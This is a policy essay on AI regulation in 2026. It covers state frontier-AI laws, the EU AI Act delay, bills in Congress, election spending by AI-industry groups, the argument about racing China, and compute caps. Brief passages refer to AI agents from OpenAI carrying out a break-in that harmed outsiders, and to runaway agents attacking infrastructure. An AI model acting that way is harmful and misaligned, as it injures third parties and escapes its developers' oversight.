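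Complying with separate state laws also costs money, and much of the cost is the same for a small company as for a large one. If complying with one state's law cost $1 million in legal and technical work, complying with twenty such laws would cost $20 million, which is about 0.03% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate but might be a start-up's whole budget. Two states' laws can also conflict, so that no company can comply with both. And states lack the federal government's classified information, which matters when testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

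The argument for a light rule is that nobody yet knows which safeguards work. If all fifty states write today's best guess into law, each will have to correct its own law later, while a single agency could change its guidance in months. In the meantime, courts can deal with fraud, negligence and defective products under existing law. Obernolte and his co-sponsor Scott Franklin made the moderate version of this case for their FRONTIER Act in July. They wanted uniform national standards for audits and incident reports instead of differing state rules, and they wanted to regulate only the few companies with the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

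These are good reasons for having one rule, but most of them would support a strict rule just as well. The case for a light rule also requires that the danger be modest or that courts can handle it. This matters because, in Han and colleagues' model, requiring precautions did harm only when accidents were unlikely and hurt nobody else. The 2025 moratorium included no federal safety standard, so companies would have had no rule instead of one rule.

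At least for frontier safety, state laws also differ less, and burden small developers less, than the word "patchwork" suggests. California exempts smaller developers from its main duties, so the start-up in the example would pay little or nothing to comply. New York's governor rewrote her state's law to resemble California's.

### What the states required and what they gave up

Scott Wiener, a Californian state senator, needed two attempts to get a frontier AI law. His first bill, SB 1047, would have made developers take reasonable care against catastrophes and keep the ability to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it covered the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. A year later he signed SB 53, under which large developers must:

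- publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks;
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
- leave employees free to report dangers without punishment.

The full duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with over 10²⁶ computing operations. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate.

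New York's RAISE Act also began as a stronger bill. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as killing or seriously injuring 100 people. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators had agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Developers must still report safety incidents within 72 hours and publish information on their safeguards. The law takes effect in January 2027.

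Technology companies had lobbied against both SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, so the changes are what one would expect if acceleration pressure weakened regulation. Each governor also gave a reason that a cautious official could accept. Hochul wanted New York and California to share a benchmark, applying the argument against a patchwork of state laws to her own state. When states match each other in this way, the law that companies object to least can become the standard for all of them. Yet Trump's order threatening state laws did not stop Hochul from signing about a week later.

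### Europe's delay

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, and companies that make or use "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to comply with its main duties from August 2026. In July 2025, executives of several dozen European companies asked for a two-year pause. A European Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause and no grace period, but in November the Commission proposed a delay.

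In 2026, the Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates. The rules for high-risk systems used on their own now apply from December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and the rules for those built into products such as machinery apply from August 2028. The Commission said the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late, that some countries had not yet named their regulators, and that it wanted to reduce costs and make Europe more competitive.

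This is close to the best kind of evidence that pressure weakens regulation, because officials publicly stood by a rule and then gave it up after companies asked them to. But the standards really were late, and companies can't follow standards that don't exist yet. A regulator with no interest in speed might also have postponed the duties, though perhaps for less than 16 months. The delay affected rules for products such as hiring software, but it did not change the separate duties on providers of general-purpose models, including the frontier developers whose models are the most dangerous. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

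### Three bills in Congress

Congress has moved slowly on AI legislation. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Stronger proposals came in the weeks after the November elections. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each of the three main bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ in how much the government would do itself.

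| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main demand | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before an advanced model's release | Binding safety standards, before internal use as well as release |
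| Control over pace | None specific | None specific | Limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act is the closest to what Amodei asked for in November. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require a company to limit the growth of its models' capabilities or the inputs to its research, and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. The bill would also make developers liable when a model does something unintended that harms outsiders, which directly addresses the kind of harm done in the Hugging Face break-in.

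Most of the bill's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. If Amodei was right in September to fear a takeover of the internet within 6 to 12 months, the danger would come well before most of the measures took effect. However, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

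None of these bills is law, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. Democrats will control Congress from January, but AI regulation will need 60 votes in the Senate, as the accelerationists' campaign group points out. Trump could also veto it. However, Hashim and colleagues consider the MONITOR Act's licensing system close to how his administration already handles new models. If they are right, an administration that began by removing barriers now checks models before release, and the dispute is partly over whether to put those checks into law.

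Even Anthropic, the developer most in favour of regulation, has argued for weaker terms. In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act as it then stood and thought it might make dangerous releases even harder to prevent legally. Six weeks later, in his November essay, Amodei asked for much stronger regulation. He may have changed his mind again on his own or in response to the criticism. Either way, legislators have reason to compare what a company publishes with the text its lobbyists circulate.

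### Who paid for the campaigns

Both sides spent heavily on the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The main accelerationist network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. Greg Brockman and his wife together gave it another $25 million, and gave a separate $25 million to the committee aligned with Trump.

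Much of the opposing money also came from the industry. Anthropic gave $40 million to the non-profit arm of Public First, a network that backs candidates who favour stronger safeguards, and Amodei and some of Anthropic's researchers gave to the network's super PACs. Teachers' unions and AI-industry employees fund Guardrails Alliance, which tries to make accepting the industry's money a political liability. It had raised $11.7 million by October, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026).

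*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) uses a tracker run by the newsletter Transformer to add up what each side had reported spending for or against candidates by 6 November. The accelerationists had spent $27.9 million and their opponents $44.4 million. Early in the campaign the accelerationists had been ahead, $8.15 million to $3.56 million.

Other counts differ because they cover other groups or other kinds of payment. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives $79 million across 68 seats, from a separate tracker. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers, executives and investors had given over $180 million to political groups. That figure includes Anthropic's money and counts donations, which a group can save or spend on things other than candidates.

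Leading the Future launched with about $100 million in backing and ended with just over $20 million. Subtracting the whole $27.9 million its side spent leaves more than $50 million. Some of that probably paid for staff and general advertising. Some may have been pledges that donors never fulfilled, since Brockman withdrew a planned second $25 million, partly in response to a revolt among OpenAI's employees. Outsiders can't trace all the rest. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the network had routed more than $30 million through new companies in Delaware. A watchdog says this breaks disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

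### Did the money decide the elections?

The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported that an early advertisement warned that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June despite the larger spending on his behalf. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat did not hand the seat to an opponent of regulation.

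In November it backed candidates in three competitive races, and all three lost. In the largest race, its committees spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham for Senate in South Carolina, according to press accounts. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." All three candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, so they might have lost no matter how much anyone spent on them.

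Public First offers a better test because it backed candidates from both parties for the same reason. Of the candidates it supported in Gage's list, the Democrats won and most of the Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who beat the Republican backed by Public First. Party predicted these results much better than either side's spending or position on AI.

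The same problem affects the record of the two groups that campaigned against recipients of AI money. Their lists had 11 names in total, and every candidate lost. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio was on both lists, so the groups targeted ten people, nine of them Republicans. Gage herself warns that the effects of the money and the wave are hard to separate.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans to lose had records it rated as favourable to AI. This would suggest that those records contributed to their losses if far fewer than 13 in 15 of the Republicans who kept their seats in close races had similar records. Without that comparison, the figure may only reflect what Republicans in close races tend to think.

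Win rates also don't measure deterrence, which may be the effect donors want most. A legislator who sees a colleague face $8 million of hostile advertising may drop a bill without anyone spending a dollar against them. David Sacks backs a group that planned to score legislators on their support for Trump's AI agenda before choosing whom to help, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Nobody can count the bills that such threats prevented. But the cryptocurrency industry shows how a group can look powerful by backing favourites, and legislators who notice this have less to fear. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) calculates that the industry's main committee won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

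The threat also mobilized opponents. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he began giving to candidates open to regulation after seeing what Leading the Future was doing. By October, safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million. Leading the Future had meanwhile reported no new donations for a quarter (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Wiener, the sponsor of California's law, won a seat in Congress with Public First's support.

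### Data centres on the ballot

On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the side opposed to development won 40. Voters approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped construction, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that some towns there banned data centres outright and others banned those using more than 25 megawatts. A large AI training site needs many times that much power.

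The Democratic wave can't explain these results. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas that restricted data centres. But the 41 places don't represent the country, since people tend to organise a vote where a project already worries them. Voters also talked mainly about electricity bills, water and noise, and a town can reject a data centre for those reasons without having a view on whether OpenAI should test its models for longer. The developer can also build somewhere else.

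Polls gave very different figures for how much the issue mattered, but they can all be true. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) noted that only 3% in NBC's October poll named AI data centres as the country's most important issue. According to Mills, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said during a Newsweek webinar that AI came last among the things that drove votes, at 1%. Someone who votes mainly because of prices may also blame data centres for the electricity bill, and would count in the 56% but not in the 3% or the 1%.

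There is little sign that the issue changed many votes between parties. Democrats who mentioned data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, though Reason suggests that Republican candidates had by then turned against data centres as well. Most Republican voters opposed having a data centre nearby and still voted Republican, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). The issue did change what candidates were willing to say. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both grew more sceptical of data centres before polling day. Abbott lost his governorship and Shapiro kept his.

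### Enforcement under older laws

Officials can act against a developer without waiting for an AI law. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July break-in, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). In ordinary accident cases, a company is rarely at fault for a harm it could not have expected, but often is if it ignored warnings. The emails that OpenAI employees sent to executives about poor monitoring could therefore matter a great deal. Eight other state attorneys general had sued OpenAI in October under consumer-protection law, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors.

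The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The commission relies on its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices:

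- A practice is *deceptive* if it misleads consumers about something that affects their choices.
- A practice is *unfair* if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid, and if the benefits don't outweigh the injury.

A developer that advertised a safety procedure and then skipped it might be guilty of deception. This makes published frameworks slightly more binding than they look, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less, so that they have fewer promises to break. The unfairness test suits harm to customers better than harm to third parties, such as a hospital that never bought the product. The commission also usually can't fine a company for a first offence under its power over unfair and deceptive practices.

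The inquiries show that an administration that favours speed will still investigate developers. They may not reflect concern for safety, because Curi reported that Trump's allies had by then turned on Anthropic and on safety advocates, and a subpoena can also be used to pressure a critic. But the commission had also questioned OpenAI, whose president is a large donor to Trump's side, so a purely political explanation is less likely.

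Older laws mostly apply after harm has occurred, and may take years to work. Persily thinks they can address some specific injuries but are inadequate for existential risk. Their advantages are that they already exist and that supporters of a light federal rule rely on them. Someone who argues that courts make new rules unnecessary should want California's lawsuit to go ahead.

### Weakened, delayed or provoked

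Acceleration pressure has weakened regulation in some places. The clearest American example is Trump's removal of the reporting duty in January 2025. New York's RAISE Act lost a ban and 90% of its maximum fines between the legislature's vote and the governor's signature, after companies lobbied against it. Governor Hochul's wish to match California's law partly explains these changes, but that law was itself the milder successor to a bill that companies had helped defeat.

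Delay is harder to attribute to this pressure. Congress is slow on most subjects, and Europe's standards would have been late in any case. Without pressure from developers and the White House, Congress might still have passed nothing by December 2026. But the push for preemption did use up time, as legislators argued for a year and a half about which state rules to cancel before the strongest federal bills appeared. A developer that wants to move fast benefits from every month in which Congress fails to agree, even if its own proposals never pass. The United States still has no binding federal safety standard for frontier models.

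The pressure also provoked some of the regulation that its supporters feared. Eliosoff's donations are a direct example. The 99 to 1 vote and the disappearance of preemption from the main bills suggest that asking states to give up their laws for nothing in return was a mistake. But OpenAI's agents probably did more than any campaign group to change minds in Congress, and voters' electricity bills did more to change what candidates said. Haste contributed to the break-in, and so to the demand for rules.

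The fourth claim in the case for scrutiny holds in a limited form. People who want faster AI can weaken a rule when they need to persuade only one president or governor, and they can benefit when a legislature does not act. They have failed to win open votes on the subject, even after raising about $100 million.

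## The claim that slowing down would hand the lead to China

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American labs must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Amodei had reasoned in a similar way in January, when he called any substantial slowing untenable. The full argument against an American slowdown has four premises:

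1. China is racing for the same goal as the United States.
2. It is close enough to overtake.
3. It would not match an American slowdown.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the danger of haste.

The argument needs all four, and some have much better support than others.

### What China wants from AI

The Chinese government's published plans are mostly about using AI. Its 2017 development plan and its newer "AI Plus" initiative aim to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, education and public services, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. China's military and security agencies also want AI for defence and attack. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek says it is working towards AGI, and Alibaba, which plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, has named superintelligence as its ultimate goal.

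China also regulates AI more tightly than the United States in several respects. Hyams cites its rules to protect children, restrictions on deepfakes, and a court ruling that companies can't replace workers with AI. In September 2026 the head of its Ministry of State Security argued that AI threatens the Communist Party's rule and called for more control. Beijing is clearly willing to restrain AI companies for political reasons, but these rules are weak evidence that it would limit the pace of progress, because a developer could obey all of them and still train the strongest model it can.

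In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft suggests that Beijing thinks it has technology worth protecting, but the controls would not slow any developer in China.

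China wants to be strong in AI, and some of its companies share OpenAI's goal of building artificial general intelligence. There is much less public evidence that its government is racing to build superintelligence.

### How far behind China is

Brookings puts China's best models "several months or more" behind the American frontier. The research group Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that the gap had averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. Both figures may understate the gap, because developers can train models to do well on the tests researchers use and because American companies do not release some of their strongest models.

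The gap in computing power is much larger. Chinese companies own about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to an Epoch estimate that Hyams cites. That may be enough for one very large training run, but it leaves little for experiments and serving customers. However, the estimate excludes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported that American authorities suspect one provider, Singapore-based Megaspeed, of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

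The United States tried to close the rental route with a rule that took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get around chip export limits. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". Nvidia's H200 chip is rated at about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them, far fewer than a frontier training run needs. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

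The H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, is the best that China can buy with a licence. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, and that they were "probably many years behind". He was defending his government's policy, so he had reason to play down Chinese progress. But if he is roughly right, China will find it hard to overtake the United States as long as better models need more computing power.

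### How much of China's progress depends on America's

Chinese companies may be years behind in chips, but their models are only months behind. Good engineering and rented chips partly explain why the gap in models is smaller. So does distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

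On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had already defended the practice as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is indeed common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap between American and Chinese AI has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and nobody has published a measurement that would settle the disagreement.

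The answer matters because copying makes China's pace depend on America's. Hyams concludes that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones probably will too. The table uses a simple example to test this, assuming that Chinese developers start seven months behind and normally advance as fast as American ones.

| Slowdown by all American developers | American lead afterwards, if Chinese progress is independent | If half of it depends on American progress |
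|---|---|---|
| Complete stop for six weeks | 5.6 months | 6.3 months |
| Half speed for a year | 1 month | 4 months |
| Complete stop for a year | None (China leads by 5 months) | 1 month |

The last column is too favourable at first, because Chinese developers could keep learning from models that American companies had already released. But copying alone can't take a developer past the model it copies. To move ahead, Chinese companies would need their own discoveries and enough chips to use them.

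Short delays would therefore reduce the lead only slightly, while a long halt by one country could eliminate it. Amodei's proposed waits of 60 to 90 days fall in between. If each new model doubled the speed of research, these waits would set developers back by six to nine months over six generations. That is about the whole current lead if Chinese progress is independent.

This helps explain why Amodei wants export controls as well as pacing. Anthropic has called for tighter limits on chips and a crackdown on distillation, which it thinks could give democracies a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. If the lead were 18 months, American developers could stop for a year and still be six months ahead, even if Chinese progress didn't depend on theirs at all. Cutting off distillation would weaken Hyams's argument that China would slow down automatically, but it would also give American developers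 more room to slow down if China didn't.

Faster American development doesn't necessarily widen the gap with China, because when an American company releases a stronger model, its rivals abroad can learn from it. Speed widens the gap most when a company keeps the new model to itself and uses it for research, which is also when outsiders know least about the model's dangers.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

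Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), AI comes seventh in a list of eight items, just before the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. The two governments agreed to:

- hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November;
- set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

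Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

The White House's account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), matches the Chinese one on the dialogue and the channel but uses Trump's term "super intelligence". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, pointed out that the White House account doesn't define an incident. Neither government announced a limit on training, a common safety test or any form of inspection. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported no major breakthroughs.

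A hotline between the American and Chinese governments gives neither country a reason to develop AI more slowly, but it could prevent a disaster. If runaway AI agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might think the American government had attacked, and a quick call could correct the mistake.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. That goes further than the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that Trump and Xi left their disputes over chips and export controls unresolved.

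In public, the United States has been more reluctant than China to accept common limits. In Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). After the September meeting, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had written that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

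Xi gave up little by saying this. China is behind, so it has an obvious interest in asking the United States to be careful, and Xi may hope for looser chip controls in return. He has also not publicly offered to cap what Chinese developers may train. But Washington has not publicly offered to slow down if China does the same, so the claim that China would never match a slowdown remains a prediction.

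### Selling chips, withholding them or rejecting the race

Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He welcomed the incident channel but insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. These aims are consistent, because a larger lead would make it safer for American companies to slow down. The position also suits Anthropic, which would face weaker competitors if Chinese companies had fewer chips and could not learn from Claude. But pursuing a larger lead may make cooperation harder, since China has little reason to accept limits from a country openly trying to keep it behind.

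Jensen Huang has argued for selling chips to China and keeping open models available. He thinks Chinese developers who build on American chips remain dependent on American technology, while a ban gives China's own chipmakers a protected market. Chinese companies can now buy the H200 but mostly don't, which counts against the first claim. It may support the second, because years of restrictions gave them good reason to develop an alternative.

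Huang also has money at stake. He resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, but he was still Nvidia's fourth-largest investor, with a stake of about 3.61%, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026).

Hyams calls the race argument a "self-serving con" and thinks the belief in a race is itself the danger. He points out that the administration warning about China also reopened sales of Nvidia's chips there, which is a fair charge of inconsistency. Trump also suggested in November that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions related to Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, ABC News reported. But a government can handle a real threat badly, so its inconsistency doesn't show that the threat is false.

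Hyams also recalls that the United States answered the Soviet atomic bomb with international cooperation, but he leaves out that both countries kept building bombs for decades. He is on the board of Guardrails Alliance, a campaign group that gains support if voters stop believing that the US is in a race with China, so his interest is more political than commercial.

Believing there is a race can help create one, because each government may speed up if it expects the other to. Exaggerating China's progress is therefore risky as well as misleading, especially if rivals cut safety precautions most when they think the race is close, as they do in the formal models.

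### Would a Chinese lead be worse than haste?

China's government censors its citizens and jails its critics, so people can reasonably fear what it would do with a decisive advantage in AI. But a model that its developers can't control would be dangerous whichever country built it. And a lead of a few months would be decisive only if the leader could turn it into lasting power, which recursive self-improvement might allow.

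People who agree on these facts may still weigh the dangers differently. Suppose a slowdown would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by five percentage points, and a Chinese lead would be half as bad as a catastrophe. Slowing down is worthwhile unless it raises the chance of a Chinese lead by more than ten points. If a Chinese lead would be only a tenth as bad, the limit rises to 50 points. Someone in Brazil or India, who may trust neither government, might judge the relative harm of a Chinese lead very differently from an American official.

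A lead also makes the world safer only if the leader uses some of it for safety work. Companies that are seven months ahead could spend three months on testing and still be in front. If they never slow down for fear of losing the lead, the lead gives them no extra time for safety.

The China argument is therefore a strong objection to a long halt by the United States alone, but a weak one to delays of a few weeks or to safety tests that take less time than the American lead. It would become stronger if a Chinese developer released a better model than any American one, if Chinese factories began making competitive chips in large numbers, or if Beijing refused a limit that both sides could verify. Washington could find out whether Beijing would refuse by proposing such a limit, to take effect only if China accepted it too.

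## Whether speed can be limited: precedents and technical means

Neither Washington nor Beijing has much reason to accept a limit on AI unless it can check that the other is complying. Governments and scientists have faced this problem with other technologies that some people badly wanted.

### Five earlier cases of restraint

| Technology | Motive to proceed | Who could proceed | What outsiders could detect | How long restraint lasted |
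|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (joining genes from different organisms) | Strong among scientists, with profits still to come | Many university laboratories | Little beyond publications and grant applications | Months for the moratorium, years for strict safety rules |
| Human reproductive cloning | Weak | Specialised laboratories | Little before a birth | Since 1997, with no confirmed birth |
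| Nuclear weapons tests | Very strong | A few governments | Most explosions, but not small underground ones at first | Since 1963 for members' tests in the atmosphere |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Strong until substitutes appeared | Chemical manufacturers in many countries | The gases themselves, in the air | Since 1987 |
| Supersonic passenger flight over land | Moderate | A few aircraft makers with state support | Every sonic boom | In the United States, from 1973 to at least 2025 |

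In July 1974, prominent biologists asked their colleagues to suspend some recombinant DNA experiments because they feared the experiments might create bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried genes from cancer viruses. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that required more secure laboratories for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, issued its own rules in 1976, then relaxed them within a few years because the feared accidents had not happened.

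Asilomar is the closest precedent for pacing, since the scientists waited for safeguards and then resumed their work. But the pause lasted only months, hardly any company depended on the research at the time, and a laboratory that broke the later rules could lose its grant. Frontier AI developers get their money from investors and customers, who mostly want them to continue.

Restraint on human cloning has lasted much longer, mainly because few people want a clone. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so trying the same with people would also be cruel. Dozens of countries ban human cloning, but the United States has no confirmed case even without a federal ban. A similar norm did not stop a scientist who wanted to break it. In 2018 He Jiankui announced in China that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and a court jailed him only after their birth.

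Nuclear weapons are a better comparison because the motive to develop them was similarly strong. The 1963 test ban covered the atmosphere, space and the sea but left out underground tests, because the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on the inspections needed to tell small explosions from earthquakes. Both kept testing underground for decades, and the world's stock of warheads grew until the mid-1980s. Efforts to keep the weapons from spreading to more countries worked better. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and about nine do today. But inspectors didn't discover a secret Iraqi programme until after the 1991 Gulf War.

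Chemical companies resisted limits on ozone-depleting gases for over a decade, until the largest producers saw that they could sell substitutes. Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring the gases in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported an unexplained rise in emissions of one banned gas. Others traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

Supersonic flight was so unprofitable that banning it over land cost airlines little. Concorde burned so much fuel that only 14 Concordes ever carried paying passengers. In 2025, as companies were developing quieter designs, President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban.

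These cases can't show how often restraint succeeds, because people remember them as examples of it. They do suggest that restraint lasts when the motive to proceed is weak, a substitute is available, or cheating is easy to see. The motive to develop AI is very strong, and no substitute promises the same profits. Like nuclear weapons, AI requires scarce equipment that only a few organisations can afford in quantity and that inspectors can look for. But anyone can copy a finished model in minutes, and much of the progress comes from ideas that leave no physical trace. When governments banned the nuclear tests they could detect, testing moved underground. A limit on AI that covered only large data centres could likewise shift progress towards better algorithms.

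### Limits on computing power

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes between limits on the inputs to AI development, safety gates that a model must pass, and speed limits on progress itself. Compute caps are the main input limit. A regulator can estimate the compute used in a training run from the number of chips, their speed and the running time, without judging whether the model is dangerous.

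A fixed cap on computing power becomes less restrictive over time, because better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less computing. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that this efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. An older estimate, which covers only the first stage of training, is threefold a year.

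Suppose a law limits every training run to 10²⁴ operations. The table shows how many times that amount of computing a developer would have needed when the law passed to match the best model it can later train under the cap.

| Yearly improvement | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 times | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 10 times | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 50 times | 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 |

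By Epoch's best guess, the largest training run allowed under the cap after two years would match a run of 10²⁶ operations today, the size at which California's law begins to apply. The regulator could lower the cap each year to compensate, but it would have to know the rate of improvement. If it assumed a threefold improvement each year and the actual rate was tenfold, the cap would be about 11 times too loose after two years.

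The cap might loosen more slowly than this, because some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Epoch describes a comparison of a newer model design with an older one that found a 6.3-fold saving in computing for small runs and a 26-fold saving for runs 30 times larger. If most progress is like this, a cap on the size of runs also slows algorithmic progress. But developers under a cap can also learn from stronger models that already exist. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computing needed to match an existing model's abilities halves every two months.

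A different kind of cap limits the share of a company's computing power that goes into making models more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give the example of a company that spends 64% of its computing power on such research and 19% on serving customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an *intelligence explosion* by a year. In an intelligence explosion, AI research done by AI compresses years of progress into months or less.

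Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer. Cutting the share from 64% to 15% reduces research computing by a factor of about 4.3. The world's AI computing capacity doubles roughly every seven months, so a company growing at that rate would return to its previous level of research computing after about 15 months. The cap would keep research about 15 months behind where it would have been, and the gap would grow only if regulators lowered the share again.

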